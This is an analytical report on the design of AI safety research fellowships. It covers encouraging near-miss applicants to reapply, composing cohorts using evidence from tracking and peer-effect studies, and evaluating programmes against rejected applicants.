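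The scientists who stayed in each group had similar records before the grant decision, which is some evidence against strong selection. However, people may decide whether to reapply based on how their research goes after the decision, which their earlier records would not show.

*The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*, a replication with six funders in Europe and North America, also found higher citations among near misses who reapplied, but attributed this to selection. One peer reviewer pointed out that the result seems to come from only one funder, the Austrian Science Fund, and another that it appeared five years after the first application but not after ten. Selection now looks like the better explanation, though some people may still learn from rejection.

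The Dutch evidence shows more clearly what rejection costs. Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, compared recent PhDs who narrowly won or narrowly missed a €250,000 early-career grant. (The "Matthew effect" is the tendency for success to bring more success.)

| Later outcome | Narrow winners | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for a mid-career grant | 59% | 40% |
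| Won a mid-career grant | 26% | 10% |
| Became a full professor | 28% | 19% |

After eight years, the narrow winners had received about €180,000 more in further grants than the near misses, not counting the first grant. Publications and citations did not jump at the cut-off, so measurably better research does not explain the difference. The near misses were no more likely to have left academia or moved abroad, but many had stopped applying.

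These figures also give a rough idea of how much the lost applications mattered. About 25% of the near misses who applied for a mid-career grant won one, compared with 44% of the narrow winners who applied. If the near misses had applied as often as the winners and still succeeded 25% of the time, about 15% of them would have won a grant instead of 10%, closing nearly a third of the gap with the winners. The rest of the gap presumably reflects the first grant's effect on winners' reputations or on the quality of their next proposals.

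The American and Dutch results can both hold if rejection mainly changes who carries on. In both studies, a narrow rejection led people to drop out of later competitions. Wang and colleagues found that those who remained wrote better-cited papers. Bol and colleagues also included those who dropped out, and found that near misses received fewer grants and promotions but produced neither better nor worse research.

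A programme should not treat an earlier narrow rejection as a bad sign, or assume that rejection helps applicants. Wang and colleagues warn against deliberately putting obstacles in front of junior scientists. The more useful finding for fellowships is that good people stop applying after a decision that could easily have gone the other way.

### Returning applicants at MATS

In MATS's summer 2026 round, 569 of about 2,200 applicants said they had applied before. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* compares their results with those of new applicants.

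| | Returning | First-time |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked by a stream, all applicants | 15.2% | 6.2% |
| Ranked by a stream, empirical-track finalists | 25.9% | 14.6% |
| Average composite score, all applicants | 1.93 | 1.51 |
| Average composite score, empirical-track finalists | 2.51 | 2.44 |

Returning applicants were about a quarter of the pool but 46% of those whom streams ranked. MATS's figures suggest that the final stage contributed at least as much to this advantage as the early stages, although MATS attributes most of it to the early stages. On the empirical track, about 49% of returning applicants became finalists, compared with 31% of first-timers, making them 1.6 times as likely to reach the final stage. Returning finalists were then 1.8 times as likely as first-time finalists to be ranked.

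The finalists' composite scores were almost the same, so streams must have preferred the returning applicants for reasons other than their scores. These applicants may have known the streams' research better, had referees in the field, or already met the mentors.

None of this shows that people improved between attempts. Suppose 1,000 people apply, and 200 of them are strong. In any round, a strong applicant has a 25% chance of being ranked and the others have a 2% chance, so streams would rank 6.6% of all applicants. If 60% of the strong applicants later try again but only 15% of the others do, streams would rank 13.5% of those who return, about double the original rate, even though no one has improved. Returning applicants may also have become better at completing the application but not at research.

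MATS asked only whether people had applied before. It suggests recording which cohort they applied to and whether a stream ranked them, which would show whether most returning applicants had nearly been admitted. To measure learning, it could also give graders each person's old and new work samples in random order, without dates. If the new work scored higher, the applicant had probably improved.

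Even this would cover only people who chose to return. To learn about the others, MATS could invite a random half of its near misses to reapply. If more of the invited half came back, MATS could judge how well the extra applicants did by comparing how many people from each half were ranked by a stream. Landaud and Maurin used the same reasoning for undecided French students.

### Bringing good candidates back

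The easiest step is to tell applicants who narrowly missed that they came close. Bol and colleagues recommend telling unsuccessful applicants in detail how far they were from the funding line, so that good candidates do not overestimate the odds against them. In summer 2026, 393 people advanced with at least one MATS stream but received no offer. An email to each of them should give a broad band, such as "reached the last stage", because an exact rank would make a noisy judgement look precise.

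Writing specific feedback to all 393 applicants would take about 98 hours at 15 minutes each. A language model could draft comments from the scores, but bad advice could be worse than none. MATS's coding scores barely predicted mentors' ratings, so telling someone to spend six months improving their coding score might waste their time. It is safer to comment on the work itself, for example by pointing out that the applicant drew a conclusion without testing an obvious alternative. Even these comments may teach people to please the reviewers instead of doing better research.

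A personal invitation to the next round could prompt people to reapply who would not do so on their own. If it raised the share of near misses who reapply by 19 percentage points, the size of the Dutch gap, MATS would receive about 75 more applications, which would take about 25 hours to read at 20 minutes each. Letting invited applicants skip the first screen would take more of the mentors' time, but it might make the invitation work better, since in Michigan a firm promise persuaded more students to apply than praise did.

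Programmes should also keep earlier scores. If 200 returning applicants could reuse the result of a four-hour test, they would save 800 hours between them. Two results together are more reliable than one. But old scores can hold back people who have improved, and they are hard to compare if the test has changed.

Counting only an applicant's best score would favour people who apply often. If a test's random error has a standard deviation of 10 points, the better of two attempts will be almost 6 points too high on average. The French bonus for first-time candidates offsets some of the advantage of repeating. A fellowship has less reason to offer such a bonus, because an applicant who has become a better researcher since last year deserves the higher score. The fellowship could let applicants reuse a recent score or take a new test, in which case only the new score would count.

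The most expensive option is to help people improve between attempts, as France does. Programmes can point near misses to ARENA's free curriculum or a part-time project at SPAR, but a paid route would help those who cannot afford to work unpaid. Paying 20 near misses $4,800 each, an older MATS rate for people who left after the training phase, would cost $96,000, as much as five full MATS stipends. A reviewer of *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding* favours bridge grants, smaller awards that support promising applicants until they can try again. A fellowship should fund such grants only if its staff think the near misses would gain more from them than five additional fellows would gain from the programme.

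All these measures could encourage people who are unlikely to succeed. About two-thirds of all the applicants whom MATS's streams ranked received offers. If the same was true of the returning applicants they ranked, only about one in ten returning applicants got a place. Assuming the rounds are independent, someone with a 25% chance in each round has a 58% chance of at least one offer in three attempts, while someone with a 2% chance in each round has only a 6% chance and may turn down other work while they wait.

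A letter encouraging every rejected applicant to reapply would therefore do some of them a disservice. The programme should personally invite applicants who narrowly missed a place to try again, and tell them how often earlier applicants in their position succeeded. It should tell people who fell far short more than once that their chances at this programme look low, and suggest other routes into the field that might suit them better. It should still let them apply, because some of these judgements will be wrong.

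## Composing cohorts: peers, rank and competition

After making offers, a programme has to decide which fellows will work together, take the same classes or compete for the same opportunities. These choices can affect how much each fellow learns. Economists have mostly studied such peer effects in schools, where a student's group can matter in four ways. Students may learn from able classmates. Teachers may pitch their lessons at the level of the group. A student's rank in the group may raise or lower their confidence. Competition may make students work harder, or make them less willing to help each other.

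These effects can work against one another. Someone who moves to a stronger group gets more able classmates and more advanced lessons, but also a lower rank and tougher competition. The balance differs between schools, so a programme needs some idea of which effects are strong before it copies another institution's way of forming groups.

### Splitting classes by level in Kenya

In a 2005 experiment, 121 primary schools in western Kenya received money to hire a second first-grade teacher and split their single class of about 90 pupils in two (Duflo, Dupas and Kremer, 2011, *Peer Effects, Teacher Incentives, and the Impact of Tracking*). Sixty randomly chosen schools put the top half of pupils by exam marks in one class and the bottom half in the other. The other 61 schools divided their pupils at random.

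After 18 months, pupils in the tracked schools scored 0.18 standard deviations higher than those in the other schools, with adjustment for earlier marks and other differences. The gain was 0.19 for the top half and 0.16 for the bottom half. A year after the experiment ended, when most pupils were back in a single class, the average gain was still 0.18.

If pupils learned only from each other, the bottom half should have done worse, because they had lost their ablest classmates. And able classmates did help. In the schools that split at random, one class was usually slightly stronger by chance. For each standard deviation by which their classmates' average final score was higher, pupils scored about 0.45 standard deviations higher themselves. Something else must have more than made up for this loss in the tracked schools. Duflo and colleagues think it was the level of the teaching. In their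 model,

Final score = initial score + effect of classmates + (teacher's effort × fit of the lesson) + chance

A lesson fits a pupil less well the further it is from the pupil's level. If the gap is too large, the pupil learns nothing from the teacher.

Kenyan teachers have good reason to aim their lessons at the best pupils. Any rewards they get depend mainly on an exam at the end of primary school, and many weaker pupils drop out before taking it. Much of the teaching in a mixed class is therefore too advanced for the bottom half. When a class contains only the bottom half, the teacher can teach at those pupils' level.

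The results for average pupils support this explanation. The best pupils in the lower class and the weakest in the upper class had almost the same earlier marks, and they did about equally well in the final test, even though the upper class's earlier marks were on average 1.6 standard deviations higher than the lower class's. Pupils who just made it into the upper class had abler classmates and a teacher who was more often in the room teaching, but the lessons were probably too advanced for them.

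Duflo and colleagues did not observe the level of the lessons directly. They found that weaker pupils gained most in basic skills and stronger pupils in more advanced ones, but they note that any successful programme might produce this pattern. The gains also seem to have depended on the type of teacher. Weaker pupils gained about 0.26 standard deviations from tracking if they had one of the new teachers, who were on short contracts and could hope for a permanent job if they did well. With a permanent teacher they gained only 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. Separate classes for beginners may therefore work only if their teachers are motivated.

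### Designed squadrons at the US Air Force Academy

The Kenyan results suggest grouping similar people together. Other evidence seemed to favour mixing the weakest students with the strongest. *From Natural Variation to Optimal Policy?* (Carrell, Sacerdote and West, 2013) tested this at the US Air Force Academy, where first-year students live, eat and study in squadrons, each with about 30 first-years. The academy had long assigned students to squadrons at random, so the researchers could measure how squadron-mates affected each other's grades.

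They found that students in the lowest third by predicted grades did better when more of their squadron-mates had high verbal SAT scores. A ten-percentage-point increase in the share of such squadron-mates raised their grade average by about 0.05 points. Students in the middle third did not seem to benefit. This difference makes careful grouping potentially useful. If everyone benefited equally from able peers, moving an able student to another squadron would help the new squadron as much as it hurt the old one.

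The researchers then randomly assigned half of the students who entered in 2007 and 2008 to designed squadrons. An algorithm placed the weakest students with as many high verbal scorers as possible, which left many of the middle students in squadrons of their own. The other half joined randomly composed squadrons, as before. The table compares grades in the designed squadrons with those in the random ones.

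| Students' predicted grades | Expected change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest third | +0.053 | −0.061 |
| Middle third | +0.016 | +0.082 |
| Highest third | +0.003 | −0.012 |

The design was meant to help the weakest students, but they did worse. This is unlikely to be due to chance, because when the researchers simulated the experiment using their earlier estimates, the weakest students did worse in only 39 of 1,000 runs.

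A survey suggests that the design went wrong because weak students studied with each other, though only about a quarter of the students gave usable answers. The share of weak students' study partners who were also weak was 17 percentage points higher in the designed squadrons than in the random ones. About 12 points of this difference arose because the designed squadrons contained more weak students, and the other five came from whom the weak students chose. They also studied with high verbal scorers less than they would have if they had picked partners at random.

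Carrell and colleagues could not rule out another explanation, that weak students need peers of average ability. Average students might be easier to approach for help, or might link the strongest and weakest members of a group. Either way, the problem did not show up in the earlier data. A few of the randomly assigned squadrons happened to contain many strong and many weak students, and the weak ones did no worse there than elsewhere. Data from ordinary groups may therefore be a poor guide to unusual ones.

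### The lasting effect of class rank

A student's rank can matter even when their classmates' average ability stays the same. Two pupils might each score 70 in classes that average 60, but one comes third behind two pupils whose very high scores pull up the average, while the other comes tenth behind nine who scored just over 70. Murphy and Weinhardt (2020), in *Top of the Class*, used such differences to study how rank in primary school affects children later, when most of their classmates are new and their teachers do not know their old rank.

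Murphy and Weinhardt followed almost 2.3 million English pupils from about 14,500 primary schools. Ranking one standard deviation higher at age 11 raised test scores at 14 and 16 by about 0.08 standard deviations. They compare this to the benefit of having a teacher one standard deviation better than average. Pupils who had been top of the class in a subject were almost 20% more likely to choose it at the end of secondary school than pupils who had been in the middle. Rank affected boys more than girls.

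Pupils may learn from a high rank which subjects they are good at, and put their effort where it achieves the most. A high rank may also make them more confident, which makes the work feel easier. In a survey of 12,000 pupils, those who had ranked higher in a subject were later more confident in it. Murphy and Weinhardt's tests favour confidence as the explanation.

Adults with a degree and several years of work behind them presumably rely less on their rank in one small group to judge their ability, but a selective fellowship changes that rank abruptly. Most MATS fellows were probably among the best students on their previous course, and half of them are now below the median of a cohort of 120. Some may conclude that they are not good enough for research, although they have only compared themselves with other admitted fellows.

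### Who gains from French "star" classes

Students in the French preparatory classes who do well enough to join a stronger group experience all four effects at once. About a third of the science preparatory schools put their best students into "star" classes for the second year. Star classes follow the same official curriculum as standard classes but spend more time on the hardest problems. They are also more competitive, in a system that already ranks students against their classmates very often.

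Landaud and Maurin (2023), in *Tracking when Ranking Matters*, studied 255 students at one prestigious school, where students usually had to finish in the top half of their first-year class to join a star class. Those who finished just above the middle were about 50 percentage points more likely to get in than those just below, and nearly 40 points more likely to reach one of the most prestigious graduate programmes. This implies that a star class raised a borderline student's chances of reaching such a programme by about 70 points.

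The effect is much smaller in a broader sample. Bonneau and Dousset (2026), in *Gender Gap in High-Stakes Exams*, used records from 18 preparatory schools to compare students on either side of the star-class cut-off. Entering a star class raised a student's chance of a place at an engineering school in the most selective tenth by about 16 percentage points, from a base of 11%. The two studies define the top schools differently. The school in the smaller study was also unusually strong, so the lower figure is probably a better guide to star classes in general.

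Borderline students in France gained from joining the star class, although they started near the bottom of it and would have been near the top of a standard class. Better classmates, harder lessons and competition must have outweighed any harm from their lower rank. But borderline pupils in Kenya gained nothing. One likely reason for the difference is that French students have already passed a demanding selection and can follow harder lessons, and those lessons also prepare them for their upcoming exams.

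To find out what happens to everyone else, Landaud and Maurin compared students who went to secondary school near a tracked preparatory school (one with star classes) to similar students who had only untracked ones nearby. Among those who reached the second year of preparation, having a tracked school nearby raised the chance of finishing in the top 10% of a major entrance exam by 4.4 percentage points, an increase of 43%. Students who were strongest at the end of secondary school gained most, while the weakest gained little. Many of the weakest enrolled at a tracked school but ended up in its standard classes.

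The gains also went mainly to richer students. In areas with a tracked school, 13% of students without means-tested aid and 5% of those with aid reached the top 10%. In other areas, the figures were 7% and 4%. Poorer students near a tracked school therefore did no worse in absolute terms, but they fell further behind their classmates.

When the number of places is fixed, one student can gain a place only if another loses one. An earlier version of the study, Landaud and Maurin (2022), contains a model of when tracking changes who wins. To illustrate the model with invented numbers, suppose 100 students compete for 20 places. The student who came first in the first year is expected to score 20 marks more in the final exam than the one who came last, and the other students' expected scores are spread evenly between them. Unpredictable differences between students have a standard deviation of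 10 marks.

| What the second year does | Places won by the top half of the first year | Places won by the bottom half |
|---|---|---|
| No star class | 16 | 4 |
| Everyone's score rises by 10 marks | 16 | 4 |
| Only the star class's scores rise by 10 marks | 19 | 1 |

If everyone improves equally, the pass mark rises and the same people get in. If only the star class improves, three students from the bottom half lose their places, even though they perform as well as before. These are the late developers, whose ability becomes clear only after the school has assigned them to the standard class. If first-year rank predicted the final exam perfectly, the students in the star class would win every place even without tracking.

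The strongest older students do not always benefit most from being grouped by ability. Landaud and Maurin cite an experiment by Booij, Leuven and Oosterbeek (2017) in which grouping first-year economics students in Amsterdam by ability helped the weakest most. The Amsterdam students had to master a standard course, whereas French preparatory students have to outperform one another on very hard problems.

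### Men, women and competitive classes

Women make up about 25% of students in France's science preparatory classes but only 20% in the most selective engineering schools, according to *How can we explain the under-representation of women at the most selective*, a summary by the French policy research institute IPP. The women start the preparatory classes with better average results than the men.

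Bonneau and Dousset used data on about 89,000 students to test whether star classes contribute to this reversal. Women were less likely than men with similar backgrounds and earlier results to enter the top tenth of schools, by 2.7 percentage points in standard classes and 6.0 points in star classes. The table shows how much star classes seem to raise men's and women's chances, as estimated by two methods.

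| Comparison | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Star and standard students with similar earlier results | +27 points | +24 points |
| Students just above and just below the star-class cut-off | +19 points | +5 points |

The researchers conclude that star classes widen the gap because men gain more from them, not because the classes harm women. The comparison in the first row supports this, since women in star classes also did far better than similar women in standard classes. But the comparison probably overstates the benefit for both sexes, because it does not include the first-year results that schools use to choose students for star classes.

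The comparison at the cut-off is fairer but much less precise. The full sample was 6,630 students in the report that IPP summarised and 6,585 in the 2026 paper, but the estimates rely on the 2,275 students closest to the cut-off, of whom only 607 were women. The 95% confidence interval for women runs from a loss of about 23 points to a gain of about 34, and the difference between men and women at the cut-off could easily be due to chance. There is good evidence that the gap is wider in star classes, but the claim that borderline women gain nothing from them is uncertain.

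Star classes also cannot be the main cause of women's under-representation. Bonneau and Dousset broke down the gap in access to the top schools and found that about half of it was visible in grades at the end of the first semester, before anyone had joined a star class. Another third appeared by the end of the preparation. Women's slightly weaker performance in the entrance exams themselves explained 12%. Women valued the top schools about as much as men did.

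Nobody knows which feature of star classes helps men more than women. It is probably not rank, because students who barely get in rank low in their new class, and in England a low rank hurt boys more than girls, just as a high rank helped them more. Men may respond more to competition, teachers may treat them differently, or they may find it easier to form study groups in a class that is almost 80% male. A programme that saw the same pattern would have to change these things one at a time to find the cause.

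### What happens when scientists lose their colleagues

The best evidence on adult researchers comes from events that suddenly removed some of their colleagues. In 1933 the Nazi government began to dismiss Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists from German universities. Some departments lost several of their best people, while others lost nobody. *Peer Effects in Science* (Waldinger, 2012) compared the physicists, chemists and mathematicians who remained. Those who had lost excellent colleagues in their own department did not become less productive than the others.

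The dismissals did much more harm to students. In *Quality Matters* (2010), Waldinger studied mathematics doctoral students at the time. An increase of one standard deviation in the quality of a department's professors raised a student's chance of publishing their dissertation in a top journal by 13 percentage points, and of becoming a full professor by 10 points.

Close collaborators can also affect a researcher's output. In *Superstar Extinction* (2010), Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang studied the co-authors of 112 leading life scientists who died unexpectedly. After the deaths, the co-authors' quality-adjusted output fell by 5% to 8% and did not recover. The loss depended more on how similar their research topics were to the dead scientist's than on whether they had worked in the same place.

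A famous researcher can also hold others back. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin found that after a star's death, the star's collaborators published less in the field and outsiders published more. The outsiders' papers drew on different earlier work and were unusually likely to be highly cited. Outsiders may have been reluctant to challenge a field's leader while that person was alive.

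These studies suggest that a fellow's mentor and direct collaborators matter more than the general quality of the cohort. But the German professors were established and already had colleagues elsewhere, while most fellows know few people in the field. Fellows may therefore learn more from the people they work beside than the professors did. The studies also measure publications, so they would miss other benefits, such as hearing about a job or deciding to found an organisation together.

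### Forming groups in a fellowship

Nobody seems to have published a study of how the make-up of an AI safety cohort affects its members' research, so any advice has to rest on studies of schoolchildren, students and professors.

Because estimates of peer effects vary so widely, a programme should choose applicants mainly for their own research, and use their likely effect on the rest of the cohort only to decide between near-equals. If the average peer effect in Kenya applied to fellows, admitting someone one standard deviation weaker than the alternative would make each of the other fellows do very slightly worse. Their losses would add up to about 0.45 standard deviations, almost half the direct loss from admitting the weaker person. If fellows are more like Waldinger's professors, the extra loss is close to zero.

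Teaching is easier because a fellowship can offer separate workshops for beginners and advanced fellows, as the Kenyan schools did. It should choose the beginners' teacher for skill rather than availability. It should also group fellows separately for each subject, since a physicist may need an introduction to software engineering but not to linear algebra. Fellows can be allowed to change groups after a session or two, so that a poor first placement does little harm.

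When fellows work in pairs, the best way to match them depends on how their skills combine. Suppose a programme has two fellows with a skill of 8 and two with a skill of 4.

| If a project's quality depends on | Total quality, similar pairs (8 with 8, 4 with 4) | Total quality, mixed pairs (8 with 4, twice) |
|---|---|---|
| The sum of the two skills | 16 + 8 = 24 | 12 + 12 = 24 |
| The product of the two skills | 64 + 16 = 80 | 32 + 32 = 64 |
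| The more skilled partner | 8 + 4 = 12 | 8 + 8 = 16 |

Pairing people of similar ability is best when a serious mistake by either one would make the project fail, while mixed pairs are best when one good idea is enough and the other person can help carry it out. Most research probably involves some of both, and nobody has measured the balance in AI safety. Complementary skills may matter more than overall ability, since an engineer and a theorist who are equally good can each do something the other cannot.

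The Air Force experiment suggests that people may not mix just because a programme puts them in the same building. A cohort with a few professors, many beginners and nobody in between could easily split into two groups. Shared work is a more reliable way to mix people than a seating plan. For example, a programme could ask each fellow to review a draft by someone from another stream every two weeks, changing the pairs each time. It could also place some fellows of intermediate experience in each office, since they might help to connect the others.

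A programme could test such ideas at almost no cost by assigning offices or review partners at random. To have a good chance of detecting a benefit as large as the one in Kenya, it would need at least 1,200 fellows, or about ten cohorts the size of MATS's. Several programmes could reach that number sooner by running the same experiment and pooling their results.

### Ranking and competition for extensions

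French preparatory schools rank their students because the entrance exams will rank them too. Research has no such exam, so a fellowship has less reason to publish a ranking. Results from English schools suggest that a low rank can discourage people for years, and French results give some reason to worry that competitive settings benefit men more. A ranking would also be inaccurate, since MATS's application scores only weakly predicted how mentors later rated its fellows. Mentors can instead compare a fellow's work with a fixed standard, such as whether another researcher could reproduce the result, and with what the same fellow produced a month earlier.

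Some competition is hard to avoid. Several fellowships, including MATS, let some fellows continue for several months after the main programme, and there may not be enough places for everyone who wants one. Fellows then have a reason not to help each other, but the strength of that reason depends on how the programme allocates places.

Suppose one fellow's advice raises a colleague's chance of an extension from 50% to 60%. If the number of places is fixed, everyone else's chances must fall by 10 percentage points in total. In a cohort of 120 competing for the same places, each of the others loses less than a tenth of a point on average. In a stream with two fellows and one place, the fellow who gave the advice loses all 10 points. Programmes should therefore avoid giving each small stream its own quota, and compare candidates across the whole cohort as far as mentors' time allows. Programmes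 with enough money and mentors can remove the problem by extending everyone who meets a standard announced at the start.

Neel Nanda's trial phase limits the damage in another way. Participants are rivals, but they work in pairs on the research sprint that largely decides who continues, so each has a strong reason to help their partner. Nanda could make the results depend less on one partner by having participants switch partners halfway through the two-week sprint, but each project would then have only a week. Switching would be easier in a longer trial, and programmes that choose fellows for extensions after 12 weeks have time for several projects with different partners.

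Programmes can also reward help directly. Mentors see only part of what happens in a cohort. Before deciding on extensions, staff could therefore ask each fellow to name two or three people outside their own project who had improved their work, and to say how. Fellows might agree to name each other if they knew the number of mentions counted, so the specific examples would be more useful than a total. The examples would also help staff find people who are good at supporting other researchers, such as future research managers, who are particularly hard to recruit.

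## Measuring what the programme adds and whom it wrongly rejected

Programmes usually judge a finished cohort by how many of its members have found jobs or published papers. A high number may mean that the programme taught people a lot, or only that it chose people who would have succeeded anyway. To tell which, a programme needs to know what happened to similar people who did not take part, and its rejected applicants are the obvious group to follow up.

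### Why alumni counts mislead

BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact* shows how much an alumni count can differ from a programme's effect. In 2022 BlueDot offered places on its alignment course to 342 of 450 applicants. By early 2024, 123 of the 342 were working more or less full-time on AI safety. BlueDot then checked the applications of those 123 to see what they had been doing or planning before the course.

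| Position before the course | Alumni later working on AI safety |
|---|---|
| Already working in the field | 18 |
| Hoping to enter the field | 85 |
| No stated interest in an AI safety career | 20 |

BlueDot believes most of the last 20 would not be in the field without the course. At roughly £440 per student, the course cost about £150,000, which is £1,200 for each alumnus in the field but £7,500 for each of those 20. The higher figure may be unfair to BlueDot, since some of the 85 might have given up or taken longer without the course, but data on alumni alone can't show how many. BlueDot could have looked up the 108 applicants who did not get an offer and compared them with the 85.

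Surveys add a second problem, because not everyone answers. In 2024 MATS published a survey of alumni from its first four programmes. Only 72 alumni (46%) replied, and 78% of those who replied were working on alignment. The share among all alumni could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the non-respondents worked on alignment, to 90%, if all of them did.

A later MATS survey, from the third quarter of 2025, suggests that successful alumni are more likely to reply. About 95% of the 106 respondents in its breakdown by cohort said they worked at an AI safety organisation, whereas MATS reports that 75% of all its pre-2026 alumni work in the field. The definitions may differ, but MATS recommends treating the survey as an upper bound.

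Asking alumni what would have happened otherwise doesn't solve this. In the 2024 survey, 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS, but the report doesn't separate the two answers. In the 2025 survey, 32 people credited MATS with improving their skills, 30 with strengthening their CV, 24 with giving them professional connections and 21 with a mentor's reference. If a fellowship mainly improves CVs, some of its alumni may get jobs ahead of equally good people who didn't take part. Employers would still benefit if the fellowship saved them the work of finding good candidates.

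Alumni counts are also a poor way to compare programmes. A commenter on Arb Research's *Impact assessment of AI Safety Camp* recalled that the camp, a part-time research programme, admitted about 80% of applicants in 2018. A fellowship that admits 5% should have more successful alumni even if it teaches them nothing. More than one programme can also count the same person among its alumni. Chris Clay looked up more than 600 current and former fellows of nine fellowships for *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* and found that over 10% had gone on to another fellowship.

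### What exam schools added in Boston and New York

Some American cities have "exam schools", public secondary schools that choose their pupils partly or wholly by an entrance test. Many families compete for places, and the pupils do very well. *The Elite Illusion* (Abdulkadiroğlu, Angrist and Pathak, 2014) tested how much of this success comes from the schools themselves. The 2012 version of the study gives detailed results for three exam schools in Boston and three in New York.

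The study uses regression discontinuity. In Boston, each applicant gets an admission score that combines school grades with the entrance test, and each school has a cut-off. The researchers plotted applicants' later test results against their admission scores. They fitted one line to the pupils below the cut-off and another to those above it, then measured the gap between the lines at the cut-off. Ability rises gradually with the admission score, so pupils just above and just below the cut-off should be almost the same apart from the offer. If later results jump at the cut-off, the offer is the likely cause.

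Some pupils turn their offer down, so the effect of attending a school is larger than the effect of an offer. Researchers estimate the effect of attending by dividing the jump in results at the cut-off by the jump in attendance, as in the German study of school tracks. At O'Bryant, the least selective of the Boston schools, 72% of 12-year-olds just above the cut-off enrolled and none of those just below it did, so the effect of attending is about 1.4 times the effect of an offer.

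The pupils who got in had classmates with much higher scores in earlier maths tests. The table shows how much the classmates' average score rose at each cut-off, and where pupils would mostly have gone without an offer. The Boston figures in the last column are for the younger applicants.

| School | Rise in classmates' earlier scores (standard deviations) | Usual alternative |
|---|---|---|
| O'Bryant (Boston) | about 0.5 | Ordinary public school (100%) |
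| Latin Academy (Boston) | about 0.5 | O'Bryant (83%) |
| Latin School (Boston) | about 0.5 | Latin Academy (91%) |
| Brooklyn Tech (New York) | about 0.5 | Other public school (86%) |
| Bronx Science (New York) | about 0.2 | Other public school (72%) |
| Stuyvesant (New York) | about 0.2 | Bronx Science (50%) or Brooklyn Tech (32%) |

The pupils' own results barely changed. Across all the Boston state English tests, an offer had close to zero effect, and the study was precise enough to detect an effect of about 0.08 standard deviations. In New York English exams, the estimated effect was 0.01 standard deviations, with a margin of error of about 0.02. Boston offers also had no clear effect on SAT scores or on whether and where pupils went to college. The main exception was English at about age 16 in Boston, where Black and Hispanic pupils gained about 0.17 standard deviations.

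Regression discontinuity measures effects only near a cut-off, so it might miss large gains among the most talented pupils. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues partly addressed this by using pupils' earlier state tests. Every test involves some luck, so a few very able pupils had an admission score close to the cut-off. The quarter of Boston applicants with the best earlier results were 0.5 to 0.6 standard deviations ahead of the average exam-school pupil, and they seemed to gain no more than anyone else.

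This is good evidence that the schools did little for the ordinary test scores of very able pupils. It does not cover pupils who were far above the cut-off on every measure. State tests also don't measure whether a pupil learned university mathematics or met a future collaborator, and the study did not follow anyone into a research career. At the most selective schools, most pupils who missed out went to another exam school, so the comparison there is between two elite schools.

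Some selective programmes do benefit their students. The study cites research in Romania and in Trinidad and Tobago that found gains from selective schools, and borderline students in France gained a lot from star classes. A fellowship also provides a mentor and paid time for research, which an exam school does not. But a programme can have excellent alumni and fierce competition for places even if its effect is close to zero, so each programme has to measure its own effect.

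### An audit of 17 programmes

AI safety programmes have published very little that would help. Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to the field, checked what 17 of them publish about their results, including MATS, ARENA, SPAR, BlueDot, Astra and the Anthropic Fellows Program. Thomas-Walters's *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026) reports these counts:

| Published by the programme | Programmes (of 17) |
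|---|---|
| A comparison group or follow-up of rejected applicants | 0 |
| Outcome measures chosen before a cohort began | 0 |
| Full cost per outcome | 1 |
| Response rate for the survey behind its claims | 2 |
| Caveats next to its headline figure | 2 |

Thomas-Walters estimates that funders have spent at least $70 million on such programmes. The audit also found that the best-funded organisations tended to share the fewest details. AI Safety Camp, which runs on $60,000 to $300,000 a year, was the only one to commission an outside assessment and publish it in full. Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that the camp did so because its fundraising had largely failed, and that richer organisations had less reason to. His explanation may well be right, but it also suggests that funders were not asking for published evidence.

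The audit slightly overstates how easy a comparison would be. According to the audit, all 17 programmes reject a large majority of their applicants, but BlueDot offered places to 76% of its applicants in 2022. The audit also covers only what programmes publish. Kidd says that Coefficient Giving, a large funder of the field, has carried out several detailed internal investigations of MATS. These may be excellent, but outsiders can't check them and other programmes can't learn from them.

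ML4Good, which runs short AI safety bootcamps and was not among the 17, published an impact assessment in response to the audit. The assessment includes a survey response rate, an attempt to account for people who did not reply, a full cost per outcome and measures chosen before the alumni survey. It has no comparison group, but ML4Good says it will try to follow up rejected applicants from its next cohort. Kidd said MATS was working on an update to its 2024 report.

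### The dispute over following up near misses

Thomas-Walters proposes a regression discontinuity using the scores that programmes already have from past rounds. A programme would look up where people on either side of the cut-off were working 18 months after the decision. Much of this information is on LinkedIn and in conference proceedings, so the study would not depend on surveys.

Another commenter suggested going further and choosing one MATS cohort at random from the best applicants. Most of Kidd's objections were to this idea. He argued that AI may reach human level within a few years, so every cohort counts, and even slightly weaker fellows could waste the time of the most valuable mentors. Thomas-Walters answered that this is a reason to prefer the retrospective study, which would not change any cohort. Looking up all 189 people whom streams ranked in summer 2026 would also take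 MATS only about 47 hours, at 15 minutes each.

Kidd also described mentors as MATS's main clients. They volunteer their time, they choose their own fellows, and the best of them want only the strongest candidates. This is a good reason not to randomise a whole cohort, but MATS could still toss a coin between two applicants, only when a mentor would be equally happy to supervise either.

Kidd also said that the most important results, such as new organisations and senior jobs, usually take 6 to 18 months to appear. That would delay any study of the current cohort, but everyone who applied before mid-2025 has already passed 18 months. In those older rounds, streams reviewed their own applicants, so the same score could mean different things in different streams. The study should therefore compare people whom the same stream considered in the same round.

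According to Kidd, MATS aims above all to get people into AI safety careers faster, including people who would have got there anyway. A simple count at 18 months could miss this benefit. But as Thomas-Walters pointed out, the time someone takes to find a first job in the field is easy to observe, so a study could compare that too.

A harder problem is that a few people may produce most of a programme's value. One commenter who had selected participants for ML4Good guessed that the top three in a group of 15 often have more impact than the other 12 combined. We would learn almost nothing about those three from a comparison near the cut-off. Thomas-Walters replied that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without a fellowship, so the programme may make more difference to people near the cut-off.

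This reply is only partly convincing, because a small change to an exceptional person's career can matter a lot. Suppose a star researcher does 20 times as much useful work per year as a marginal fellow. If the fellowship brings the star into the field three months sooner, the gain equals five years of the marginal fellow's work. If it makes the marginal fellow 20 percentage points more likely to have a ten-year career in the field, the gain is two years on average. These numbers are invented, but the programme could add most value through people who would have entered the field anyway.

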